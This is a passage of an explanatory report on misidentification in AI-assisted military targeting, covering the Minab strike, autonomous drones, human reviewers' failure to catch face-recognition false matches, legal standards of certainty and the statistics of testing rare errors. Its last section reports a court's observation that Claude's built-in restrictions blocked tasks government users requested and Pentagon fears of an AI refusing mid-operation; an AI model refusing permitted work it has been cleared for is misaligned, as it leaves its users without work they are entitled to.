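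The full US inquiry could settle several of these questions, including which list contained the school and who approved the strike. US Central Command received an initial version in April 2026. Cohen's sources said that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows such a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the November elections.

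UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* also reports that the same experts accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity.

### The Kargu-2 drone in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. In 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down the troops and their supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive and destroys itself when it attacks.

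According to the panel, the people who deployed these weapons had programmed them to attack without a data connection to an operator. If so, the Kargu-2 met the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The panel described what the weapons could do, but it did not document a particular attack in which one chose its own target or report that one had killed anyone in this mode. The panel also wrote that the weapons engaged the troops "remotely", which could mean that people were steering them.

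The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone selects targets by itself and said an operator has to press a button before it attacks. This describes the drone's intended use and is not evidence of how fighters used it in Libya. A log from a recovered drone might show whether an operator ordered the attack, but none is public.

The case therefore provides neither an error rate nor a single confirmed error. The attack was on fleeing soldiers and their convoys. A weapon that picked out trucks on that road could have hit a military truck or a similar one carrying a family out of the area, and someone who later found the wreck might be unable to tell whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

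### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack alone

Jamming often cuts the radio link between a Ukrainian or Russian drone and its pilot near the end of the flight, because the drone is then low and close to the enemy's transmitters. Both sides have responded with automatic final guidance. The pilot marks a target on the video feed, and software on the drone follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

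This kind of drone is not an autonomous weapon system under the definition used so far, because a person selected the target. A drone that flies to an area, searches for vehicles and attacks one without further human action would qualify. Both kinds can use the same camera and detector, and an update could turn one into the other, so the wreckage may not show which kind was used.

Automated final guidance can cause errors even if the pilot chose the right target. If the tracker jumps to another object after the link has failed, the pilot cannot correct it. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, the pilot has no control for the last 20 seconds. In that time a soldier can raise his hands or a civilian car can pull up beside the target, and nobody can call off the attack.

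Few accuracy figures are public. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer, Matviyuk, who says that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate of the miss rate. The figure that matters to civilians is how often the software locks on to something that is not a target, which this estimate does not measure.

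### Why the causes are hard to tell apart

Nearly all of the documented errors come from decision-support systems. This does not show that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes, because armies use decision support far more widely and its errors leave witnesses, such as the officers who reviewed Lavender's lists or the analyst who wrote a note about Minab. A drone that selects its own target has no reviewer who could later talk to a journalist, and it usually destroys its records when it explodes.

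Outsiders cannot calculate an error rate even for decision support, because they would need to know how many targets the software proposed, how many of them the force attacked, and who or what was really there. For Somalia, the number of strikes is known but not which of them used Maven. For Lavender, there is a count of recommendations and a reported error rate, but no matching list of strikes. According to O'Connor, 13,000 targets had been struck in Iran by the end of the first month. If the school was the only error among them, the error rate would be very low, but if 1% of the records were as outdated as the school's, 130 targets would have been wrong.

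The next table sets out where the best-supported fault lay in each case, and whether better recognition would have prevented it.

| Case | Best-supported fault | Would better recognition have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lavender, phones that changed hands | the data linked a phone to the wrong man | no, unless the system also checked who was using the phone |
| Lavender, police and rescue workers | the army's definition of an operative was too broad | no |
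| Gaza checkpoints | a false match or a wrong entry on the list | only with false matches |
| Barisha | the commander took a real vehicle for a threat | no |
| Minab | an old record and warnings that people missed or bypassed | probably not, unless someone used it to recheck old sites |

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI can amplify earlier human mistakes about targets as well as misidentify them. At Minab, this would mean taking an entry that had been in a database for more than ten years and presenting it to a commander as one of the day's priorities. The paper criticises the debate about Minab for concentrating on whether an AI system mistook a school for a military site. Most identification errors in recent wars look like recognition failures from the outside, because the weapon hit something that was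 not a lawful target.

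## How well human reviewers catch false matches

People approved the strikes at Minab and Barisha, and officers reviewed the names on Lavender's list. Armies and police forces usually respond to concerns about machine error by promising that a person will check the result. This check protects bystanders only if the reviewer can tell a false match from a true one. Researchers have tested this ability mostly with faces, and most people are bad at it.

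According to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, the average person makes mistakes in 20% to 30% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces, and passport officers do about as badly. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites similar findings for notaries and supermarket cashiers. Recognising someone you know is much easier, which may be why people expect to be good at comparing strangers.

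### A test with 801 reviewers

The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored a large test of how well people catch the software's false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of 2,087 people. They sorted the pairs of different people into three bands by how strict a threshold each pair's score would pass, then took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band.

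Each of the 801 untrained volunteers then saw nine of these false matches and three true pairs, all from one algorithm. They had no time limit and did not know the algorithm's verdict. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "certainly different" to "certainly the same", and "not sure" counted as different.

| False match rate (FMR) of the band | False matches that reviewers accepted |
| --- | --- |
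| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% |

The middle figure is calculated from the study's measures of sensitivity and bias. Reviewers recognised only 67% of the true pairs and wrongly rejected the rest.

These figures are probably too pessimistic in one way, because the researchers chose the most similar strangers in each band and the true pairs with the lowest scores above the strictest threshold. The test was easy in other ways, because the photographs were sharp and well lit and the volunteers saw no verdict on the screen that could sway them. Three-quarters of the pairs were false, which may also have made people more willing to answer "different".

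Although the four algorithms were about equally accurate, the share of their false matches that reviewers accepted in the strictest band varied almost twofold. People find some software's mistakes easier to spot than others, and a buyer can't learn this from a benchmark that tests the software alone.

### Why a stricter threshold leaves harder mistakes

At a low match threshold, facial recognition software confuses people who share only a general likeness, such as two young men with round faces and short beards. A reviewer may notice at once that their ears or noses differ. Raising the threshold removes these pairs and leaves only people who look nearly identical. People and software partly agree on which faces look alike, so the remaining false matches tend to be hard for the reviewer to catch too.

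Far fewer false matches get past reviewers at a stricter threshold, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the software makes a million comparisons between different people. At an FMR of one in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and at the rates in the table reviewers would accept nearly 90 of them. At an FMR of one in 100,000, it produces ten, and reviewers would accept two or three. An army that loosened its threshold because a person would check the results could approve at least 30 times as many false matches.

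Good software also makes the reviewer's job harder by making false matches rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only one pair in ten was. About one in 200 of the London Metropolitan Police's alerts was false. Nobody has published what share of false matches people would miss at that rate, but it could well be more than half if they had only the pictures to compare.

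### Poor images and trained examiners

Reviewers of drone footage will seldom see passport-quality pictures. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of police portraits, each with one sharp picture and one reduced to low resolution. Participants had 15 seconds per pair. The researchers also ran the ArcFace network on the same pairs. The certainty score in the table gives full weight to a definite answer, half to a "probably" and none to "unsure".

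| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's certainty | ArcFace correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

People's accuracy could fall below 50% because "unsure" was never a correct answer. Their certainty hardly fell until the last row, so a reviewer's confidence gives a commander little warning that the picture is too poor to use.

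At 10 pixels, the software was right about 95% of the time and people were right about half the time, so a person who overruled it would usually have been wrong. At 5 pixels, about what an ordinary lens gives from 100 metres, neither the software nor people were any use. Merino and colleagues chose difficult pairs, which lowers the scores, but they also made the images easier to match than real drone video by shrinking good portraits, which have no blur, steep angles or haze.

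Training helps while the picture still contains enough detail. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that trained forensic examiners and "super-recognisers", who have an unusual natural talent for faces, both outperform the general population. Super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers, while examiners used the whole confidence scale. Examiners can therefore give a commander useful warning when the evidence is weak.

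Even forensic examiners can't recover detail that the camera didn't record. Merino and colleagues summarise an earlier test by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts compared studio portraits with surveillance pictures. The experts were right 94% to 99% of the time on the best pictures and 45% to 54% on the worst. They were also less certain when the picture quality was lower.

Not all professionals have this level of skill. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, put the average error of professional facial examiners in simulated searches at around 30%, with wide differences between individuals. Many agencies also let staff use the software without training in comparing faces.

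### Seeing the machine's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer can show it by accepting a wrong match, or by missing a danger because the system raised no alert. In most real reviews, the person already knows that the software has reported a match. The 801 volunteers did not have this information.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how being told whether two faces match affects people's own judgment. They gave 376 volunteers pairs of faces on paper. Some saw only the faces, and others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different people" for the other half.

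| Label | False matches accepted | True pairs recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Howard and colleagues found that the labels changed how alike two faces had to look before a volunteer answered "same", but did not make volunteers worse at telling faces apart. The effect was similar to changing an algorithm's threshold. It was the same whether the labels supposedly came from a person or a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's.

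Every match that reaches a reviewer of a targeting system effectively carries the label "same person". In this experiment, that label increased the acceptance rate for false matches by about a third compared with no label. Telling reviewers to ignore the label may not be enough to prevent this effect. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments in which wrong labels lowered accuracy even though participants were asked to disregard them.

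People rely more on automated systems when the task is hard. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found this with masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants first answered alone, then saw the answer of a simulated system that, as they had been told, was right 92.3% of the time.

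The system's answers helped people most when they had the least time to view the pictures. But even with this help, people were on average less accurate than the system alone, and when its answer was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three viewing times. They overruled some of its correct answers and adopted some of its mistakes. A person who has only the same two pictures as good software may therefore make the final decision less accurate.

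Reviewers' accuracy also depends on how the screen presents a match. Mueller and colleagues told participants that their software was more than 99.9% accurate, and it made no errors on the pictures in the study. No participant reached 100% accuracy. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" became more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more mismatches. This effect was smaller when the screen showed a similarity score, because people relied on the software less when the score was close to the threshold.

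A score can also mislead reviewers if it looks more meaningful than it is. Stewart and Kukucka had 149 people act as examiners and compare a surveillance picture of an armed robber with three lookalikes the researchers had found online. The researchers randomly gave the candidates "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated whichever candidate had the highest score as looking most like the robber, but they did not choose that candidate more often.

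More worryingly, 110 of the 149 participants chose one of the three candidates. Only 37 said that none of them was the robber, which was almost certainly correct. When the researchers instead attached random details about the candidates' pasts, participants most often picked the one with a record of similar crimes. A targeting file that lists a man's suspicious contacts beside his photograph could influence a reviewer in the same way.

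### An experiment with military cadets

Soldiers might resist automation bias better than the public because they train for decisions with serious consequences. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. It repeated the design of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

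Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a randomly correct or incorrect suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the suggestion against a guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested. Relying more on a better-tested adviser is sensible, and the cadets' doing so suggests that training may reduce automation bias.

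Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret. The advice was correct in about half of the trials, so 45% would mean that people rejected nine in ten correct suggestions. The count apparently includes every trial in which people kept their first answer, even if it already agreed with the advice.

People sometimes reject a machine's correct identification, with terrible results. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the US warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew overrode the identification and shot the airliner down.

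The cadets' result is encouraging, but they were students who could see the right answer and faced no danger. The result does not cover cases where the software fails to mark something, such as a family beside a vehicle, or show how carefully officers review targets in war. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced, although Kahn and colleagues think reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

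### What review does to a list of mostly false matches

In the earlier example, a camera that recorded 100,000 people, 100 of them on a watch list, produced 68 true matches and 999 false ones. If a person reviewed every match and accepted them at the rates that Edakoth and colleagues measured, they would accept about 46 of the true matches (68 × 0.67) and about 85 to 210 of the false ones (999 × 0.085 to 999 × 0.21).

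| Stage | True matches | False matches | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before review | 68 | 999 | 6% |
| After review, 8.5% of false matches accepted | 46 | 85 | 35% |
| After review, 21% accepted | 46 | 210 | 18% |

Human review removes about 79% to 91% of the false matches and makes the remaining matches three to five times as reliable, but most of them are still wrong. Review also reduces the number of listed people found from 68 out of 100 to 46.

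These numbers are only an illustration, because they combine one system's error rates with the results of reviewers who saw another system's mistakes. The miss rate in the example is typical of pictures taken from a distance or at a bad angle, while the reviewers had clear portraits and no verdict to influence them. Real reviewers would probably do worse on the poorer pictures, but most false matches would be easier to catch than the close lookalikes in the study.

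If the share of strangers wrongly flagged stays the same, a longer watch list also gives reviewers closer lookalikes. Assuming each comparison is independent, a system that wrongly flags 1% of strangers has an FMR of about one in 10,000 with 100 people on the list, but one in a million with 10,000 people. The lookalikes from the longer list would therefore be at least as close as the hardest ones that Edakoth and colleagues tested.

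### How a match shapes the search for evidence

Police are supposed to treat a facial recognition match as a lead and look for other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that followed a mistaken match. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* counts at least 14 people. In several of these cases, investigators collected evidence that seemed to confirm the match but largely repeated it.

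Robert Williams's case is unusually well documented because he sued the city of Detroit. Merino and colleagues describe how police searched about 49 million photographs for a shoplifter, using a surveillance picture they had rated as poor. Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. An expired driving licence photograph of Williams came ninth on one list. His current licence photograph was also among those searched but appeared on neither list, which was a reason for doubt. An analyst still picked him and reported several matching features.

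The police had no eyewitness. They showed the surveillance video to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who then chose Williams from a set of photographs. The employee had seen only the same poor video that the software had searched, so this identification was not independent of the software's match. The police did not check Williams's alibi before arresting him.

Even an eyewitness can repeat the software's mistake. Face recognition picks out people who resemble the culprit, so an innocent person it selects is likely to stand out in a line-up because of the same resemblance. In New York, a victim identified Trevis Williams from a line-up after a face recognition match, although he was 20 centimetres taller and 32 kilograms heavier than the man she had first described.

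Some police reinforced false matches by steering the witness. After facial recognition matched Christopher Gatlin to a grainy picture of a partly covered face, officers led an injured security guard to identify him. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail. In other cases, police made arrests despite clear evidence against the match. They held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reports that police arrested Robert Dillon on a "93 percent match" for a crime about 300 miles from his home.

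These cases do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many other wrongful arrests never became public. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it. The people wrongly arrested in these cases could eventually produce an alibi or go to court. If a drone crew mistook a man for a wanted commander, they might take the men around him for bodyguards and his change of cars for an attempt to escape, and a strike would leave him no chance to correct them.

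### Checking a match against other evidence

Human review is still useful. Untrained people with good pictures rejected about four in five of even the hardest false matches, and Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better. People can also notice scars, tattoos and other details that an algorithm may ignore. But the Federation of American Scientists says people often can't correct the software's errors, because both struggle with the same difficult pictures. It was answering a commentator who argues that a simple rule requiring extra confirmation would largely remove the risk of discriminatory results.

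The disagreement partly depends on what counts as confirmation. A second reviewer who looks at the same two photographs may be misled by the same resemblance. Howard and colleagues cite research in which pairs of people did no better than the more accurate person in the pair, or did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Reviewers can reduce this problem by judging the faces before they learn the software's result or each other's judgments. A force could also mix matches with pairs the software rejected, so that reviewers could not infer the software's result from being sent a pair.

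Evidence from another source can help much more. Suppose analysts also require a recent intercepted call that places the wanted person at the scene, and they find one for 80% of the true matches and 5% of the false ones. Of the matches that passed review in the example, about 37 true ones and 4 to 11 false ones would remain, so 78% to 90% of these would be correct. But the force would find only about 37 of the 100 listed people.

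Some American police forces have rules based on this idea. The FBI requires other evidence to support a match, and Detroit's police must now find such evidence before they put a matched suspect in a line-up. New York's police also treat a match only as a lead, but that did not prevent Trevis Williams's arrest. London's officers can check a match more easily, by stopping the person and asking who they are, but a drone operator can't do this.

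The calculation with the intercepted call works only if the new evidence is independent of the match. A call from the commander's phone would not help much if the phone now belonged to his brother, who looks like him. An informant's report that the commander lives on a certain street would also fit any lookalike who lives there.

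## How certain an attacker must be, and how that could be shown

Some of the matches in the last example were still wrong, even with a reviewer's check and an intercepted call. Whether an army could lawfully attack on such evidence depends on how much doubt the law of war allows.

### The legal standard

Two rules in Additional Protocol I matter most. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt must be presumed to be a civilian. Under Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. Many governments take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible at the time, given humanitarian and military considerations. A commander with a second drone and an hour to spare therefore has to check more than a patrol under fire does.

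Courts judge a decision to attack by what a reasonable commander would have believed with the information available at the time. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who besieged Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that prosecutors must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. This test decides criminal guilt, so the accused gets the benefit of the doubt, whereas an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian is supposed to treat that person as one.

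According to Rosenzweig and Pacholska, lawyers generally accept that an attacker does not need absolute certainty. The duty to verify is one of means, not result, so a strike that kills the wrong person can still be lawful if the attacker checked properly. But Rosenzweig and Pacholska add that using overly unreliable recognition software could itself breach a duty of care.

Governments disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, and its military did not add a similar presumption to its Law of War Manual until 2023.

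### Why the law gives no percentage

A fixed percentage of certainty would be too loose for some attacks and too strict for others. If the law allowed attacks at 90% certainty, an army could plan a campaign in which one target in ten was a civilian, even if it had time to check further. If the law required 99.9%, soldiers could hardly ever return fire at a figure in the dark. Commanders also rarely have a reliable number to compare with a legal minimum, because the percentage that software displays can be badly wrong in a new place.

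Lawyers therefore dispute whether a tested error rate can satisfy a duty that applies to each attack. Sari's view that verification concerns the particular person or object suggests that it cannot. If 95% of the people in a camp are fighters, that figure applies equally to the fighters and to the cook. A commander who relied on it to attack someone there would not have verified that the person was a fighter.

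The opposing argument is that commanders always rely on track records, for example when they trust an informant who has been right before. A face match also differs from the camp statistic because it depends on the person in the picture. The software would probably not have reported a match for someone else, whereas the 95% figure would apply to anyone standing there.

A good error rate can therefore support a decision to attack, but the attacker still has a duty to verify the target. If five more minutes of watching would show whether the man is the commander or his brother, the attacker must keep watching, even if the system's false match rate is one in 10,000. The rate also has to be measured in conditions like those of the attack.

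### Human mistakes as the yardstick

People misidentify targets too, sometimes after hours of watching. On 29 August 2021, US crews followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack on the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid group and was carrying water containers. A drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed mistakes in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law of war.

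Better object recognition might not have saved Ahmadi, because the car and the containers were real and people misinterpreted them. But it could have detected a child whom the people watching the video had missed. The inspector general found that the child was visible two minutes before the launch.

In October 2015, the crew of a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people, after mistaking it for a different building. Their coordinates led them to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the target's description.

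Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes making a similar error. In 2009, Ramos was commanding a US Ranger platoon 20 hours into a battle in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and the platoon's snipers and machine-gunners both reported enemy movement. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

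Such cases support the argument that a machine only has to do better than soldiers. Rosenzweig and Pacholska put the human rate of correct face recognition at 97.53% and note that tired soldiers do worse. They argue that if software beat the human rate even in poor field conditions, there would be "no logical reason" to prefer human confirmation.

The 97.53% figure is a weak benchmark for war. It matches the human score in a 2009 test on cropped news photographs, many of them of famous people, and people do much worse with unfamiliar faces. Nobody has a comparable figure for combat, because to produce one, armies would have to count every time soldiers considered firing, including the times they correctly held back.

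Even with good records, comparing people with machines would be fair only if both faced the same situations. They would not if, for example, commanders sent the machine mostly to clear cases, such as ships at sea, and left many of the confusing ones to soldiers.

| Situation | Soldiers' decisions | Soldiers wrong | Machine's decisions | Machine wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 500 | 1% | 950 | 2% |
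| Confusing | 500 | 15% | 50 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 8% | 1,000 | 2.9% |

The machine is worse in both situations, yet its overall error rate is little more than a third of the soldiers'. An army that relied on the overall rate in the bottom row might deploy the machine in a city, where soldiers would make fewer errors.

Automation can also increase the number of attacks. If soldiers carry out 100 attacks and 10% are mistaken, they make 10 mistakes. A machine with half that error rate makes 20 mistakes if it allows 400 attacks. Its error rate would have to fall to 2.5%, a quarter of the soldiers' rate, to keep the total at 10. In Somalia, reported civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, mostly because there were more strikes. An army could reply that the extra strikes are precise and replace shelling that would have killed more people, but it would need evidence for that too.

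Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But Ramos thinks they face a limit in close ground combat that more data will not remove, because they calculate rather than judge. That conclusion seems too strong, since a machine could make fewer errors without judging as a person does, though testing would be needed to show whether it does.

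### How many trials it takes to prove a rare error is rare

Suppose an army wants to show that its weapon wrongly selects fewer than one in 10,000 of the people it should leave alone. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

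(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a weapon makes no errors in testing, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about three divided by the number of trials. With no errors in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To get the upper bound down to one in 10,000, the army needs 30,000 trials without an error. If the weapon makes one error, the army needs about 47,000 trials in all, and with two errors about 63,000.

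A good weapon can easily fail this test. One that errs once in 20,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing the test's 30,000 trials without an error. A bad weapon can also pass if its developer tests enough versions. If 14 versions each err once in 10,000 trials, there is about an even chance that at least one will have a clean record.

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, which field trials seldom are. A thousand villagers filmed at one site on one morning share the same light, ground, clothing and camera angle. If the software copes with the first few, it will probably cope with the rest, so each extra villager adds less evidence. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

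1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials at each site and ρ is the correlation between results from the same site. For 30 sites with 1,000 trials each and a correlation of 0.01, the divisor is 10.99, so the 30,000 trials are worth about 2,700 independent ones.

| Correlation within a site | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound with no errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
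| 0.001 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,700 | 1 in 900 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the bound 11 times worse. The correction is only approximate when errors are very rare. A record with no errors can't show whether errors cluster, so testers have to estimate the correlation from other trials in which the software did fail.

Adding sites helps much more than adding trials at each site. If the army spread the same 30,000 trials over 300 sites, with 100 at each, they would provide as much information as about 15,000 independent trials at a correlation of 0.01, and the bound would be one in 5,000. But 300 varied sites are expensive, and they would still have to resemble the place where the army will fight.

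Trials must start again after retraining, because the new network may fail where the old one succeeded. They must also start again in a new theatre, because of distribution shift. Developers could reasonably give a slightly changed network some credit for its predecessor's record if they can show that the two behave alike, but showing this for errors that occur once in 10,000 cases also takes a great many trials. An army that retrains every month to keep up with enemy disguises may never finish testing one version before it fields the next.

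Simulation can supply millions of trials cheaply and is useful for finding faults, but trials without errors bound the error rate only in the simulated world. If the simulation never includes a farmer carrying a rifle in a dust storm, more runs won't show how the weapon would respond to him.

### Weapons reviews and military testing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no maximum error rate and does not require the state to publish its review. The review also cannot settle whether a particular strike is lawful, because the attacker must still verify the target.

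Conn and colleagues propose examining each autonomous capability separately, such as face recognition or navigation, and then how the capabilities interact, because an error in one can spread to others. Developers would keep a record of the risks and of the people responsible at every stage, from design to deployment. They model this on aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through the aircraft's whole history. For face recognition, Conn and colleagues warn that coarse test data limits what a test can show, while more detailed data takes more time and money. They also ask whether a country may lawfully deploy a system designed in another.

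The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, called for realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and for new tests when a system changes, including through machine learning. These rules address disguise and retraining, but they do not specify how many trials are needed.

Policy has since moved towards speed. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts from 94 to 46 at the office that independently oversees operational testing, saying this would remove duplicated work. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cuts do not directly cancel trials, but they leave fewer independent staff to check, for example, whether 30,000 trials came from 30 sites or 300.

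The Pentagon then issued three memos on AI on 9 January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as a push for AI at "wartime speed". (The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) One memo set up a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, unless a statute imposes it.

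The testing rules in the 2023 directive are department policy, so the board could apparently waive them. It could not waive the law that requires operational tests before a major weapons programme goes into full production. But that law may not cover a programme as small as a cheap drone with new targeting software. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the January memo also appears to drop a requirement on operators' judgement.

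### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publicly disputed how reliable AI must be before it controls weapons. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

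In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote on 26 February that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Amodei accepted that such weapons may one day be critical for national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), Amodei said AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved.

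The Pentagon's public replies mostly concerned who should decide how Claude is used, not how often it errs. Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. AP's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

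SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports the fullest case for autonomy, made by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. In one of his examples, the United States has 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to make out the target. In another, a laser automatically shoots down drones approaching a base where soldiers are asleep. Michael said that Anthropic offered exceptions for such cases, but that the Pentagon could not predict every use it would need over the next 20 years.

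Michael's examples are strong because in them almost everything the weapon might hit is a hostile machine. A contract for all lawful uses could also cover a drone looking for fighters in a town, and the examples show little about that case. A ban on autonomous use without the exceptions would err the other way by ruling out the easy cases along with the hard ones.

The two sides also feared different failures of reliability. Anthropic feared that Claude would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse to work in the middle of an operation. Reducing the risk of one can increase the risk of the other, as with false positives and misses.

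On 27 February, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Courts have since disagreed about whether that was lawful. On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. The court also found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down Claude once the military has deployed it.

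On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court observed that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users requested.

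On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. The rulings concern the government's powers over a supplier and don't address whether Claude can identify targets reliably.

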